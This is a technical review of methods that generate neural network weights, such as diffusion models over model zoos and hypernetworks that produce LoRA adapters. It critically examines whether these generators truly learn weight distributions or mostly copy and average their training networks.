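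Schürholt and colleagues also combined the predictions of 15 sampled SVHN classifiers and got 77.6% accuracy, more than a single network reached after 50 epochs. Combining trained networks worked slightly better. Combining predictions helps only when networks make different mistakes, so the samples must differ from one another. But the networks in the zoo differ too, so this variety doesn't show how far the samples are from the zoo.

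This autoencoder had to process the whole weight vector at once, which limited it to tiny networks. *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth, 2024) introduced its successor, SANE. SANE aligns every network to one reference network, then cuts each layer into tokens of equal length, each holding some or all of the weights of one output channel. The autoencoder trains on short runs of consecutive tokens and gives each token its own code, so its memory use no longer depends on the size of the network. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 12 million weights, becomes roughly 50,000 tokens, of which the autoencoder processes about 1% at a time.

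Sampling from SANE takes a few example networks and some data from the task:

1. Encode the examples, and fit a density estimate to the codes at each token position.
2. Draw many new sets of codes and decode them into complete networks.
3. Run some data through each network to set the running statistics of its normalization layers, which SANE does not generate.
4. Measure each network's performance and keep the best.
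5. Optionally, use the winners as new examples and repeat.

On MNIST the selected samples reached 86.7%, compared with 68.6% for the earlier method. For ResNet-18, SANE learned from 140 networks per dataset. Its samples reached 68.1% on CIFAR-10 and 11.1% on Tiny ImageNet, a photograph dataset on which random weights score about 0.5%. No earlier method of this kind had produced a working network of that size. But the sampling started from example networks trained for 25 epochs, and networks trained that long reach 85.5% and 43.3% on these datasets. The samples were therefore worse than the examples, even though the procedure kept only the best samples.

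A test in the SANE experiments shows why results after fine-tuning are a poor measure of a generator. Schürholt and colleagues started the search from random noise instead of the example networks. The resulting MNIST classifiers began at 20.8% accuracy and reached 94.2% after 25 epochs of training, while samples that began at 86.7% ended at 92.3%. Because the final ranking reversed the initial one, only the accuracy before further training measures how good the generated weights were.

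### Diffusion on complete small networks

The output of G.pt (2022) depends on a starting network and a requested loss, so G.pt does not draw networks from the zoo's distribution in the ordinary sense. Peebles and colleagues used it for three kinds of network: a digit classifier with 7,960 weights, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5,370, and a controller with 1,250 for Cartpole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They trained a separate generator for each combination of task and performance measure.

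Each training example consists of two checkpoints from the same run, an earlier one θ with loss ℓ and a later one θ* with loss ℓ*. Noise of level j turns θ* into θ*_j, and the generator G learns to recover the clean version:

L = E ‖θ* − G(θ*_j, θ, ℓ*, ℓ, j)‖²

G is a transformer that takes both weight vectors, split into pieces, along with the two losses and the noise level. Applying the same random reordering of neurons to both checkpoints creates more training examples. To generate a network, the user gives G freshly initialized weights, their loss and a target loss close to the best in the training data. G then starts from pure noise in place of θ* and removes the noise over 1,000 steps, which yields every weight of the new network.

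One such update improves a random network much more than one step of stochastic gradient descent or Adam does. These optimizers need thousands of steps to match it, but they eventually overtake it. Zeng and colleagues later measured an average accuracy of 94.0% for generated digit classifiers and 94.4% for the training checkpoints. The generator for the digit classifiers is very large, though, with 378 million parameters, about 47,000 for each weight it outputs.

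Across a range of targets, the loss of a network generated by G.pt also rises and falls with the requested loss. Peebles and colleagues had computed the losses on test images, so the generator might have learned the peculiarities of that test set. They checked this with CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar images, and lower requests gave lower losses there too. The response breaks down when the requested loss is lower than the best loss in the training data. A lookup table that returned the stored checkpoint with the loss closest to the request would also follow requests within the range of the data and fail outside it.

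*HyperDiffusion* (Erkoç, Ma and colleagues, 2023) trained one small network for each of several thousand 3D models of airplanes, cars and chairs. Each network takes a point in space as input and predicts whether it lies inside the object. The object's surface is the boundary between inside and outside, so the network's weights, about 36,000 numbers, encode one object. The distribution over the weights of the chair networks is therefore mainly a distribution over chairs, whereas the networks in an image-classifier zoo all perform the same task.

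Erkoç and colleagues fitted each network to 200,000 points, half of them near the surface, which took about six minutes. They fitted the first network from scratch and started all the others from its weights, to keep the networks' weights close together. They then trained a diffusion model on the weight vectors, without an autoencoder. A transformer receives the noisy weights and biases of the four layers as eight tokens and is trained to predict the clean vector with a squared-error loss. Sampling takes 500 denoising steps and produces a complete network, from which a standard algorithm extracts the surface. The shared starting point helped only moderately. With independent random starts, the results for airplanes were nearly the same on three measures and worse on the fourth, which scores how realistic the shapes look.

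Erkoç and colleagues showed some shapes from their generator, HyperDiffusion, beside their three nearest neighbors in the training set, to argue that it does not simply memorize. Their main scores compare it with other shape generators. One measure pools generated and real shapes and counts how often a shape's nearest neighbor comes from the same group. The ideal score is 50%, where neighbors give no clue as to which shapes are real. HyperDiffusion scored 54.1% for chairs, 69.3% for airplanes and 73.1% for cars, and the best rival in each category scored 58.3%, 74.7% and 76.8%. The comparison slightly favors HyperDiffusion, because the researchers generated twice as many of its shapes as they needed and removed near-duplicates. They did not do this for the rivals, whose scores got worse when they tried it.

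Even a perfect score of 50% would not show that the shapes are new. The real shapes come from the same collection as the training shapes, so a program that returned randomly chosen training networks would score close to 50%. Another measure, the average distance from each test shape to the closest shape in a set, has the same problem. Zeng and colleagues report 0.026 for the training networks and 0.036 for the generated ones, where lower is better, so a program that returned the training set would score better than the generator.

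### Generating from one run's checkpoints

The best accuracies came from generators that learned from a much narrower zoo. *Neural Network Diffusion* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduced p-diff, which learns from 300 checkpoints saved at consecutive steps of one run. In most experiments, p-diff also generates very little of the network. The researchers froze all of a fully trained classifier except its last two normalization layers, then saved the 300 checkpoints while updating those layers. A normalization layer rescales and shifts the signal in each channel, using one multiplier and one offset per channel. The last two in ResNet-18 have 512 channels each, so p-diff generates 2,048 numbers. The other 99.98% of the weights come from ordinary training.

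The generator has two parts, which train one after the other. An autoencoder compresses the 2,048 numbers into a latent z of 128, with a little random noise added to its input and to the latent so that the decoder tolerates small errors. A diffusion model then learns to predict the noise ε in a noisy latent:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(√α · z + √(1 − α) · ε, t)‖²

where ε_θ is the denoising network, t is the noise step and α sets the noise level as before. To sample, the researchers denoised random vectors over 1,000 steps, decoded the results and inserted them into the frozen network. They did this 200 times and reported the best validation accuracy.

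Across 36 combinations of dataset and architecture, the best p-diff sample scored between 0.4 points below and 0.9 points above the best training checkpoint. It beat a simpler baseline, a network made by averaging the training checkpoints' weights, by a mean of 0.15 points and never by more than 0.5. Each p-diff result is the best of 200 samples, while the baseline is a single network, so selection alone may explain this small advantage.

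Wang and colleagues also used p-diff to generate all the weights of five very small networks, which had 24,000 to 81,000 weights each, and the results again matched those of the training checkpoints to within a point. They could not go much larger because training on checkpoints of more than about 300,000 weights usually needed more than the 40 gigabytes of memory on their graphics processor.

RPG (2025) removed that limit by generating a network piece by piece. For each architecture, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a publicly available classifier on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset with 1,000 categories, and saved 50 checkpoints of all its weights. RPG rescales each layer to a common range and cuts it into tokens of 8,192 weights, or 16,384 for the largest networks. Diffusing each token separately would lose the relationships between them, so a recurrent model, which carries a memory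 H from one token to the next, first produces a summary P for each token:

(P_k, H_k) = f(H_{k−1}, e_k, S)

The vector e_k encodes the position of token k, and S identifies a checkpoint. A small diffusion model then generates each token from noise, with P_k as an extra input. The diffusion model's error also trains the recurrent model. Without the memory H, the generated networks performed at chance, which fits the earlier experiment with exchanged layers.

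They sampled ten networks per architecture. The accuracies on ImageNet are in percent.

| Architecture | Weights (millions) | Trained | Best of ten samples | Average of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Atto | 3.7 | 75.2 | 74.6 | 74.4 |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.7 | 74.9 | 75.4 | 75.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 70.0 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| ViT-Small | 22.1 | 81.4 | 80.6 | 80.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 79.8 | 79.6 | 79.5 |
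| ViT-Base | 86.6 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 84.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 197.8 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.5 |

Generating the largest of these took just over a minute on one graphics processor. RPG also produced adapters with up to 113 million weights for the language model LLaMA-7B, and these matched trained adapters on seven question-answering tests. Some of the GPT-2 models that Biggs and colleagues later generated are even larger.

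RPG's accuracy is impressive for networks of this size, but two features of the set-up make it weak evidence that the generator learned a distribution. One is the input S, called a permutation state, which the researchers added because checkpoints from different runs have their neurons in different orders. In a test with checkpoints from three runs, samples reached 88.1% accuracy with S, against 88.3% for the trained networks, and performed at chance without it. But every training checkpoint has its own S, and the sampler receives the S of an existing checkpoint, so a perfectly fitted RPG would return exactly that checkpoint.

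For ViT-Tiny, the RPG model has about 1.09 billion parameters, while the 50 checkpoints it learned from contain about 285 million numbers in total. With nearly four parameters for every number in its training set, the generator has ample room to store them all.

### Why copies and averages pass the test

High accuracy shows that a generator can output valid networks, but a program that returned random members of its training zoo would do the same. That program would match the zoo's average accuracy and spread, so it would score higher than Hyper-Representations and SANE, whose samples are less accurate than the networks they were trained on.

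With checkpoints from a single run, averaging does even better than copying. Suppose that a network has one weight with a best value w*, and that near w* the loss exceeds its minimum by about

½ k (w − w*)²

where k measures how sharply the loss curves. Late in training, the weight keeps jumping around w* because each step uses a different batch of data. Take k = 1 and three checkpoints whose errors w − w* are 2, −1 and −1. Their excess losses are 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 1. The average of the three weights has an error of 0 and no excess loss. With many weights and many steps the errors do not cancel completely, but the average usually beats a typical checkpoint. Moving only part of the way toward the average helps too. A sample halfway between a checkpoint and w* has a quarter of the checkpoint's excess loss.

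These generators are often said to produce samples that match or exceed the networks they learned from. A generator that reproduced the zoo's distribution would give samples with the same average accuracy as the zoo. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, p-diff's training checkpoints average 76.9% and its samples average 77.7%, the same score as the plain average of the checkpoints. For ViT-Tiny, RPG's samples score between 75.2% and 75.4%, while its training checkpoints range from 74.7% to 75.2%. In both cases the samples are more accurate and more alike than the zoo, as one would expect if the generator's outputs cluster near the middle of its training data. The higher accuracy is therefore a sign that the generator has missed some of the variation in p(w).

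The p-diff paper also reports 93.3% accuracy for sampled MNIST classifiers, compared with 68.6% for Hyper-Representations. If p-diff learned from consecutive checkpoints there, as it did elsewhere, the two methods faced very different problems. P-diff would only have to produce a network near the center of a small cluster of nearly identical ones. Hyper-Representations had to learn from hundreds of unrelated networks with neurons in different orders, where the average of two networks is usually useless. A working sample is stronger evidence in that setting because it rules out plain averaging of the weights, though it doesn't rule out copying a training network with small errors.

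The p-diff and RPG papers measured error overlap as well as accuracy, and both reported that the sampled networks make different mistakes from the training networks. Zeng and colleagues examined this claim for p-diff and three of the other generators.

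## Generating weights for a task the generator has not seen

A generator can pass an accuracy test by copying a network from its zoo only if the zoo contains a network for that task. Researchers can therefore set a harder test by having it generate weights for a task that no network in the zoo has learned.

The request takes the form of a description c, such as a few images from a dataset, a batch of prompts or a recording of gameplay. A conditional generator learns p(w | c), the distribution of trained weights for the task that c describes, from pairs of descriptions and trained networks. (G.pt's requested loss was also a condition, but it only specified how well a network should perform a fixed task.)

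Suppose each task is to multiply the input by some number c, and each network has a single weight. The zoo holds the weights 1, 2 and 4 for the tasks c = 1, 2 and 4. For the unseen task c = 3, a generator that has learned the rule w = c outputs 3. A retrieval baseline, which returns the training network with the closest task description, outputs 2 or 4. A baseline that ignores the description and returns the mean of the zoo's weights outputs 2.33. But if the unseen task is c = 2.01, the copied weight 2 is almost right, so the test barely separates a learned rule from a lookup.

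The training loss never measures the generator's output for a held-out task description, so even a perfect fit to the model zoo leaves that output undetermined. The generator can succeed on such a task only if tasks and weights are related in some regular way. A success is more informative when the new task is far from the training tasks and when retrieving a network from the zoo would not have done as well.

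### Classifiers for new image datasets

*Diffusion-Based Neural Network Weights Generation* (Bedionita, Andreis and colleagues, 2025) introduced D2NWG, a latent diffusion model conditioned on a description of a dataset. A pretrained image model, CLIP, turns a few images from each class into features, and another network combines these into one vector z_D for the dataset. Contrastive training pulls z_D toward the latents of networks trained on that dataset and away from those of other networks. The diffusion model trains like p-diff's but also receives z_D, so it needs only a few images of a new dataset to generate weights for it.

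In one test, D2NWG generated only the head of a ResNet-18, the final layer that turns image features into class scores. It had learned from a zoo of heads trained on 20,000 subsets of ImageNet. Without fine-tuning, the best version reached 82.4% accuracy on STL-10, 60.4% on CIFAR-10, 51.5% on CIFAR-100 and 32.2% on Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds. The same backbone with no fitted head scored about as well as guessing, and an earlier hypernetwork that predicts weights from a network's architecture reached 19.5% on CIFAR-10.

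These baselines are weak. A head scores a class by multiplying an image's features by that class's weights, and averaging the features of five example images often gives good weights. The generator receives five images per class, so it may have learned little more than this averaging. A classifier built directly from those averages would have been a better baseline. STL-10, where D2NWG did best, also took its images from ImageNet.

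Bedionita and colleagues also generated heads for few-shot tasks, in which a classifier must tell five unfamiliar classes apart given one or five examples of each. Their heads beat the best competing methods by 2 to 9 points, but they sampled 50 heads for each task and reported the average accuracy of the best three. Each task has only 75 test images, so the measured accuracy of a classifier with a true accuracy of 65% has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. If 50 equally good heads made independent mistakes, the best three would score about 10 points above their true accuracy. Heads for the same task make similar mistakes, so the actual inflation is smaller, but it could account for much of the margin.

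For whole networks, the zoo contained small image classifiers fine-tuned on 30 varied datasets. D2NWG generated networks for unseen datasets, which Bedionita and colleagues trained for one epoch before testing. These networks reached 80.1% accuracy on STL-10, compared with 33.6% for a network pretrained on ImageNet, and 32.9% on Pets, compared with 6.0%. On CIFAR-10 the pretrained network was slightly ahead, 88.3% to 87.5%. On a set of 100 aircraft types, the generated networks scored 1.4%, where guessing gives 1%. Bedionita and colleagues did not compare the generated networks with a network taken from the zoo and trained for the same single epoch. Their "model retrieval" experiment covers the 30 datasets already in the zoo, not unseen ones.

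### Adapters from prompts

Liang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Drag-and-Drop LLMs*, generated LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. They fine-tuned an adapter on each of several datasets, then continued training and saved a checkpoint at every step. Each training example for the generator pairs a random batch of prompts from one dataset, without answers, with a random checkpoint for that dataset. A frozen text encoder converts the prompts into vectors c, and a convolutional network G expands them into a full adapter. Training minimizes

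L = E ‖G(c) − w‖²

G has no noise input, so it always produces the same adapter from the same prompts. Since squared error is smallest at the mean, an exactly fitted G would return the average of a dataset's checkpoints. It therefore learns the mean of p(w | c) but not its spread.

Liang and colleagues trained the generator on six common-sense datasets at a time and tested it on the seventh. The table gives accuracies in percent, with the approximate score for guessing added.

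| Held-out dataset | Guessing | Adapters for the other datasets, average | Generated adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 37.5 | 68.6 |
| OBQA | 25 | 30.2 | 40.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 39.5 | 51.6 |
| PIQA | 50 | 40.5 | 87.9 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 22.4 | 25.9 |
| BoolQ | 50 | 13.5 | 44.9 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 38.8 | 50.0 |

The generated adapters are 21 points better on average, but the baseline scores only 13.5% on BoolQ, far below what guessing would give on yes/no questions. The most likely reason is that adapters trained on other datasets make the model answer in the wrong format, such as with a letter instead of yes or no. If so, part of the gain comes from getting the format right. On HellaSwag, BoolQ and WinoGrande, the generated adapters are no better than guessing.

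For some of these tests, the unmodified language model is a fairer baseline than the average of the training adapters. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the generated adapter scored 66.3%, which is 23.4 points above the training adapters' average of 42.9% but only 1.9 points above the unmodified model's 64.4%. On ARC-Challenge, the generated adapter beat the unmodified model by 13.3 points.

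Another weakness of that result is that the generator had trained on adapters for a very similar task, since ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy are the harder and easier parts of one collection of science questions. The math experiments have a similar overlap, because one of the training datasets, Competition-Math, has the same source as the MATH benchmark used for testing. The paper's abstract describes gains over the strongest training adapters, but the tables compare against their average. The main comparisons also omit the score of the adapter with the most similar prompts, which is what retrieval would return, and the score of a plain average of all the training adapters.

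The generated adapter beat one trained briefly on ARC-Challenge itself, which reached 40.7%, although longer direct training did slightly better than the generator. The generated adapter is thus probably not a copy of a typical training adapter. Wang and colleagues cite this work when they argue that generated adapters often match or exceed fine-tuning. The average improvement over the training adapters was 12.1 points with six training datasets and 11.4 with four, but only 0.8 with three and −1.4 with two. The generator may need many examples to learn a general rule, or it may need a similar dataset in its training set.

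Averaging adapters can also fail because different factors B and A can produce the same update. If each factor is a single number, the pairs (1, 2) and (−1, −2) both give an update of 2, but their average is (0, 0), which gives no update. This problem may arise with adapters from separate runs, but not with checkpoints from one run.

In *LoRAGen*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared an adapter for a representative task with 111 others from a library of adapters for the language model FLAN-T5. Tasks with similar descriptions tended to have similar updates BA, but the similarity of the factors B and A showed almost no relation to the task. They therefore trained a diffusion-based generator to match BA instead of the separate factors. On tasks in the library, its adapters reached 96.0% of the performance of directly trained ones. On seven unseen tasks it scored 40.2%, nearly 5% better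 than competing methods.

Huang and colleagues found the correlation by comparing adapters, without a generator. It is direct evidence that tasks map to weights in an orderly way, and it makes the retrieval baseline more important. If similar tasks have similar adapters, a generator can produce an adapter for an unseen task from those of its neighbors, but the nearest neighbor's adapter may already work well.

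### Policies for new games

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a network that chooses actions. In *Policy Network Diffusion*, Liu and Ye (2026) trained policies for 20 Atari games and fitted a latent diffusion model to their checkpoints, using a compressed recording of expert play as the condition c. They then generated policies for eight games outside the training set.

Without fine-tuning, the generated policies showed no clear advantage, beating both random weights and the standard orthogonal initialization in four of the eight games. After fine-tuning, they scored highest in all eight. In StarGunner, for example, the generated policy reached 49,220 points, compared with 21,020 from the orthogonal initialization. Liu and Ye conclude that the generator learns how strategies differ between games and produces weights closer to the best policy.

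The experiment doesn't establish that much. A policy trained on any other Atari game may also be a better starting point than untrained weights, because many of these games share visual features and controls. Fine-tuning a policy from the zoo would have tested this, but the experiment used only the two untrained starts as baselines. Conditioning on expert play also requires a person or policy that can already play the new game well.

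Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Alignment to Parameter Generation*, used a similar design to forecast mobile traffic. They trained a small predictor for each base station in several cities, then generated predictors for a new city from satellite images, text descriptions and traffic patterns. As with the Atari policies, the generated weights were only a starting point. After fine-tuning on a few days of local data, the predictors improved on existing methods by up to 9.72%. Wang, Lin and colleagues chose diffusion because several different weight vectors can forecast equally well, and a generator with only one output per condition may average incompatible vectors.

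### Hypernetworks that never need trained checkpoints

All these generators learn from trained weights, whereas hypernetworks usually learn from the task loss. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, trained the same hypernetwork h both ways. It takes a written description of a task and outputs an adapter. One version learned to copy existing adapters w_c, and the other learned through the downstream loss, which is the error of the adapted language model on the task:

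L_copy = E ‖h(c) − w_c‖²

L_task = E ℓ(f(x; W_0 + h(c)), y)

Here f is the language model with frozen weights W_0, x and y are a question and its correct answer, and ℓ measures the error in the model's response. Training on L_task does not require a library of adapters.

Charakorn and colleagues found that the version trained on the downstream loss generalized better. The Decoder's *New method adapts language models without training* reports that this version averaged 66.3% on unseen tasks, compared with 61.8% for the copying version, and that results depend on how closely a new task matches the training tasks.

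The toy adapters suggest one reason for the gap. Suppose a task needs the product BA to equal c, and the library holds (1, 2) for c = 2 and (−3, −1) for c = 3. A hypernetwork trained to copy these weights must jump between arbitrary pairs. A hypernetwork trained on the downstream loss can output any weights that work, so it can learn to output (1, c) for every task. This solution varies smoothly with the task and is simple enough to extend to c = 4.

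Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, applied the same idea to documents. Their hypernetwork reads a document c and produces an adapter that lets a language model answer questions about it without having the text in its prompt. During training, the original model answers each question x with the document in view, and the hypernetwork learns to make the adapted model's answers match:

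L = E KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p_h(c)(y | x) )

KL measures the difference between two probability distributions over answers, and p_h(c) is the model with the generated adapter. On SQuAD, a reading test whose passages were not in the training set, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score that the original model got with the passage in its prompt.

Copying is a much less plausible explanation here, because an adapter stored for one passage would rarely contain the answers to questions about another. The method also works on very large models. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a hypernetwork that generates an adapter from a document, for a model with 284 billion weights. With the adapter, the model predicted the next token of unseen documents correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more than without it.

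These hypernetworks don't need to learn p(w | c), and their adapters look very different from fine-tuned ones. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters for 500 SQuAD passages, produced by Doc-to-LoRA, by a similar system called SHINE, and by fine-tuning on each passage, either to predict its text or to answer questions about it. The table gives the average adapter size, the average cosine similarity between adapters for different passages, and the share of the adapters' total squared size that lies along a single direction.

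| Base model | Source of adapters | Size | Similarity | Share in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Doc-to-LoRA | 30.2 | 0.144 | 15.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Fine-tuned on text | 5.6 | 0.005 | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Fine-tuned on questions | 3.5 | 0.014 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | SHINE | 209.4 | 0.888 | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned on text | 8.5 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned on questions | 6.1 | 0.025 | 2.6% |

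Fine-tuned adapters for different passages are almost orthogonal. SHINE's adapters are at least about 25 times larger, and nearly all of that size comes from one update shared by every passage, with only a small part that varies. Either kind of fine-tuning would be extremely unlikely to produce such an adapter. Part of the difference may come from the training objective, because neither kind of fine-tuning uses Doc-to-LoRA's training loss.

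Doc-to-LoRA is therefore good evidence that one network can compute useful weights for a new task in a single pass. But we can infer little from its success about the weights that ordinary training would reach, since many different adapters can make a model give the same answers.

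## Tests of whether generators copy their training networks

Accuracy alone cannot show whether a generator copies its training networks. Zeng and colleagues ran the most detailed tests for copying, first reported in June 2025 and revised for CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. Three of the four researchers, Boya Zeng, Yida Yin and Zhuang Liu, had also worked on the p-diff paper, so they were partly checking their own earlier claims.

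Zeng and colleagues tested four generators, each in the setting that its original paper emphasized or that its developers had released. Hyper-Representations generated house-number classifiers, G.pt generated digit classifiers, HyperDiffusion generated networks that encode airplanes, and p-diff generated normalization layers for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Only p-diff had no public trained version, so they collected its training checkpoints and trained it themselves with the official code.

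### Distance to the nearest training network

For each generated network, Zeng and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance to the nearest training network. This distance depends on how many weights a network has and how large they are, so for comparison they also measured the distance from each training network to its nearest neighbor in the zoo. A generator that draws new samples from p(w) should give similar distances, since each sample would be like one more independently trained network.

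G.pt learned from networks whose hidden neurons had been randomly reordered, so Zeng and colleagues searched every ordering of the training networks for the closest match to each generated network. The digit classifiers have ten hidden neurons, which gives about 3.6 million orderings each. For G.pt and Hyper-Representations, they kept only the last checkpoint of each run so that a training network's nearest neighbor could not be an earlier save of itself. The autoencoder in Hyper-Representations distorts networks, so they compared its samples with decoded versions of the training networks instead of the originals.

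The table gives average distances.

| Generator | Training network to nearest other training network | Generated network to nearest training network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | 50.0 | 8.1 | 0.16 |
| G.pt | 3.64 | 2.25 | 0.62 |
| HyperDiffusion | 109.5 | 7.0 | 0.06 |
| p-diff | 0.3 | 5.4 | 18 |

HyperDiffusion gives the clearest result. Of its samples, 94.4% lie within a distance of 10 of some training network, while none of the roughly 3.8 million pairs among the 2,749 training networks lie within 50 of each other. If the samples were independent draws from the same distribution as the training networks, we would not expect even one to land that close.

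The ratio also helps distinguish copies from blends. A mixture of two training networks, (1 − a) w_1 + a w_2, lies at a times their distance from w_1, so an equal blend has a ratio of 0.5. The average of many independent networks is about 0.71 times as far from each of them as they are from one another. If HyperDiffusion's samples were mixtures of two networks, its ratio of 0.06 would mean they were 94% one network, which amounts to a copy. G.pt's ratio is 0.62, so judging by distance alone, its samples could be blends.

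Zeng and colleagues also displayed 64 randomly chosen weights from each of several generated networks beside the same weights in the nearest training networks. Nearly every sample, including G.pt's, had a close match. For G.pt and HyperDiffusion, only the sample farthest from the training networks looked moderately different, and HyperDiffusion's differed because it had failed, producing a degraded airplane.

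If a generator memorizes its training networks, we can ask how many of them it reproduces. Zeng and colleagues generated 20,000 networks with HyperDiffusion and matched each one to its nearest training network. Of the 2,749 training networks, 129 had no match. For G.pt, 4,872 of 10,228 had no match after 50,000 samples. A program that returned training networks uniformly at random would miss about 2 and 77, respectively. Both generators therefore favor some training networks, G.pt much more strongly, perhaps because the researchers always asked G.pt for the lowest possible loss.

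### A rank-based score for copying

Comparing averages can hide a lot, so Zeng and colleagues also used a statistical test that Meehan and colleagues had devised for generative models in general. It needs n held-out networks, which come from the same source as the zoo but played no part in training the generator, and m generated ones. Sort all n + m by their distance to the nearest training network, and give rank 1 to the closest. If R is the sum of the generated networks' ranks, then

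U = R − m(m + 1)/2

Z_U = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

The smallest possible R is 1 + 2 + … + m = m(m + 1)/2, so the smallest possible U is zero. U counts the pairs of one generated and one held-out network in which the generated one is farther from the zoo. If two held-out networks lie at distances 5 and 7 from the zoo and three generated ones at 1, 2 and 6, the generated networks have ranks 1, 2 and 4, so R = 7 and U = 7 − 6 = 1. The one pair counted is the generated network at 6 and the held-out network at 5.

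If a generator sampled from p(w) perfectly, its samples would be farther from the training networks in about half of all pairs, so U would average mn/2 and the score would be near 0. The denominator is the standard deviation of U for such a generator. Scores far below 0 indicate copying, and scores far above 0 indicate underfitting.

For HyperDiffusion, n = 606 and m = 666. If every generated network is closer to the zoo than every held-out one, then U = 0. The expected value mn/2 is 201,798 and the standard deviation is about 6,543, so

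Z_U = −201,798 / 6,543 = −30.8

This is the lowest score possible with these sample sizes, and it is HyperDiffusion's actual score. Hyper-Representations scored −13.6 and G.pt −8.5, which Zeng and colleagues also count as severe memorization. They warn against comparing scores between generators, because the number of held-out networks differs. In general the lowest possible score is

−√(3mn / (m + n + 1))

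so a smaller test cannot give a score as low as −30.8 however blatant the copying.

Z_U reaches its floor once every sample is closer to the training networks than every held-out network is. At the floor, a generator whose samples lie at a distance of 7 gets the same score as one whose samples lie at 1, so Z_U is good for detecting copying but poor for measuring how close the copies are.

### Errors and the noise baseline

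Two networks can have similar weights and still behave differently, so Zeng and colleagues also compared outputs. The generated classifiers divided the space of images into nearly the same regions as their nearest training networks, and the generated airplanes differed from training airplanes only in small details such as the edges of the wings. For Hyper-Representations, a generated classifier gave the same answer as its nearest training network on 98.5% of test images, whereas a training network agreed with its nearest neighbor on 75.6%. The corresponding figures for G.pt are 98.2% and 97.9%, but these are not very informative, because two digit classifiers that are each 94.5% accurate must agree on at least 89% of images.

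Error overlap is the number of images that both networks get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. It is more sensitive than agreement because it ignores the images that both get right. Suppose two networks each get 50 of 1,000 images wrong. If they share 40 of those mistakes, the overlap is 40/60, or 0.67. If their mistakes are unrelated, they share about 2.5, and the overlap is 0.03. Agreement on all 1,000 images would change much less, from at least 94% to about 90%. Zeng and colleagues computed each generated network's overlap with every training network and kept the highest value.

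A network can have a low maximum overlap with the training networks just because it is inaccurate, so the score needs a control. Zeng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights of training networks, choosing the amount so that the noisy copies had about the same maximum overlap as the generated networks. They then compared accuracies. Adding noise requires no knowledge of how trained networks vary, so a generator that has learned something about p(w) should lose less accuracy at the same overlap.

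For G.pt and Hyper-Representations, noisy copies of training networks often matched or beat the generated networks' accuracy at the same level of error overlap. HyperDiffusion does not produce classifiers, so the comparison used the distance from a generated shape to the closest test shape instead of accuracy, and the distance to the closest training shape instead of error overlap. Noisy copies and generated networks did not differ significantly on either measure. In these three cases, generators with hundreds of millions of parameters or more did no better than adding noise to a stored network, which takes a few lines of code.

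### Why p-diff looked like an exception

P-diff passed these tests. Its samples lie far from the training checkpoints, and they are more accurate than noisy copies of the checkpoints whose errors overlap with the checkpoints' errors to the same degree.

The nearest-neighbor test can mislead here because the zoo consists of consecutive checkpoints from one run. Each checkpoint is about 0.3 from its nearest neighbor, but two picked at random are 6.9 apart on average. Similarly, if 300 points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 5.4, neighboring points are 0.1 apart and random pairs are 6.9 apart on average. The center is 5.4 from every point, so the test would rate it as very novel even though it is just the average of the points.

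Zeng and colleagues found that p-diff's samples gather near the average of its training checkpoints. They compared the samples with two kinds of new network made without a generative model. They made one kind by averaging the weights of 16 randomly chosen training checkpoints, and the other by fitting a separate Gaussian distribution to each weight across the zoo and sampling every weight independently. Both kinds closely matched p-diff's samples in accuracy and error overlap, and all three lay near one another on a two-dimensional map of the weights.

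They also repeated the experiment with an ImageNet classifier, in case the limited variety of CIFAR-100 had caused the earlier result. P-diff again did no better than the interpolation baselines. Of its generated weight values, 84.4% fell within one standard deviation of the training mean, compared with 68.7% of the training values. If both sets of values are roughly normal with the same mean, the standard deviation of the generated values is about 70% of that of the training values.

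To see how narrow that region is, Zeng and colleagues compared it with the distances between the 300 classifiers of the same design they had trained from scratch to roughly the same accuracy. Those networks are 46.1 apart on average, though part of this distance may only reflect neuron order. Still, p-diff's samples are on average 6.3 from its training checkpoints, so they probably stay close to one trained network. P-diff finds slightly better weights there, as averaging does, but it has no information about what a different training run would have produced.

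### The search for causes

Zeng and colleagues looked for evidence on whether copying comes from the generators, the size of the model zoos they were trained on, or a property of weights that makes them hard to model.

The generators have room to store their training data because they have many more parameters than the data has numbers. Hyper-Representations has 223 million parameters for a zoo containing 7.1 million numbers, a ratio of 31 to 1. The ratio is 16 to 1 for P-diff (9.6 million to 0.6 million), 14 to 1 for HyperDiffusion (1.4 billion to 101 million) and about 5 to 1 for G.pt (378 million to 81 million, counting only the final checkpoint of each run).

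HyperDiffusion can store data with no structure. Zeng and colleagues replaced either one layer or every layer of the training networks with fresh random weights and retrained the generator. With every layer random, the average distance from a sample to the nearest training network was 0.8, while the training networks were 16.0 apart. All the versions scored −30.8. The result was the same when the networks had trained for only 200 or 400 epochs instead of the usual 670 or so.

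Zeng and colleagues conclude that HyperDiffusion memorizes weights without capturing meaningful patterns. Their experiment shows only that the generator has enough capacity to memorize anything, so a good fit to real weights is not evidence that it found a pattern in them. A model that can store noise may still learn a pattern when the data contain one. The stronger evidence against HyperDiffusion is that it also produces copies when trained on real weights.

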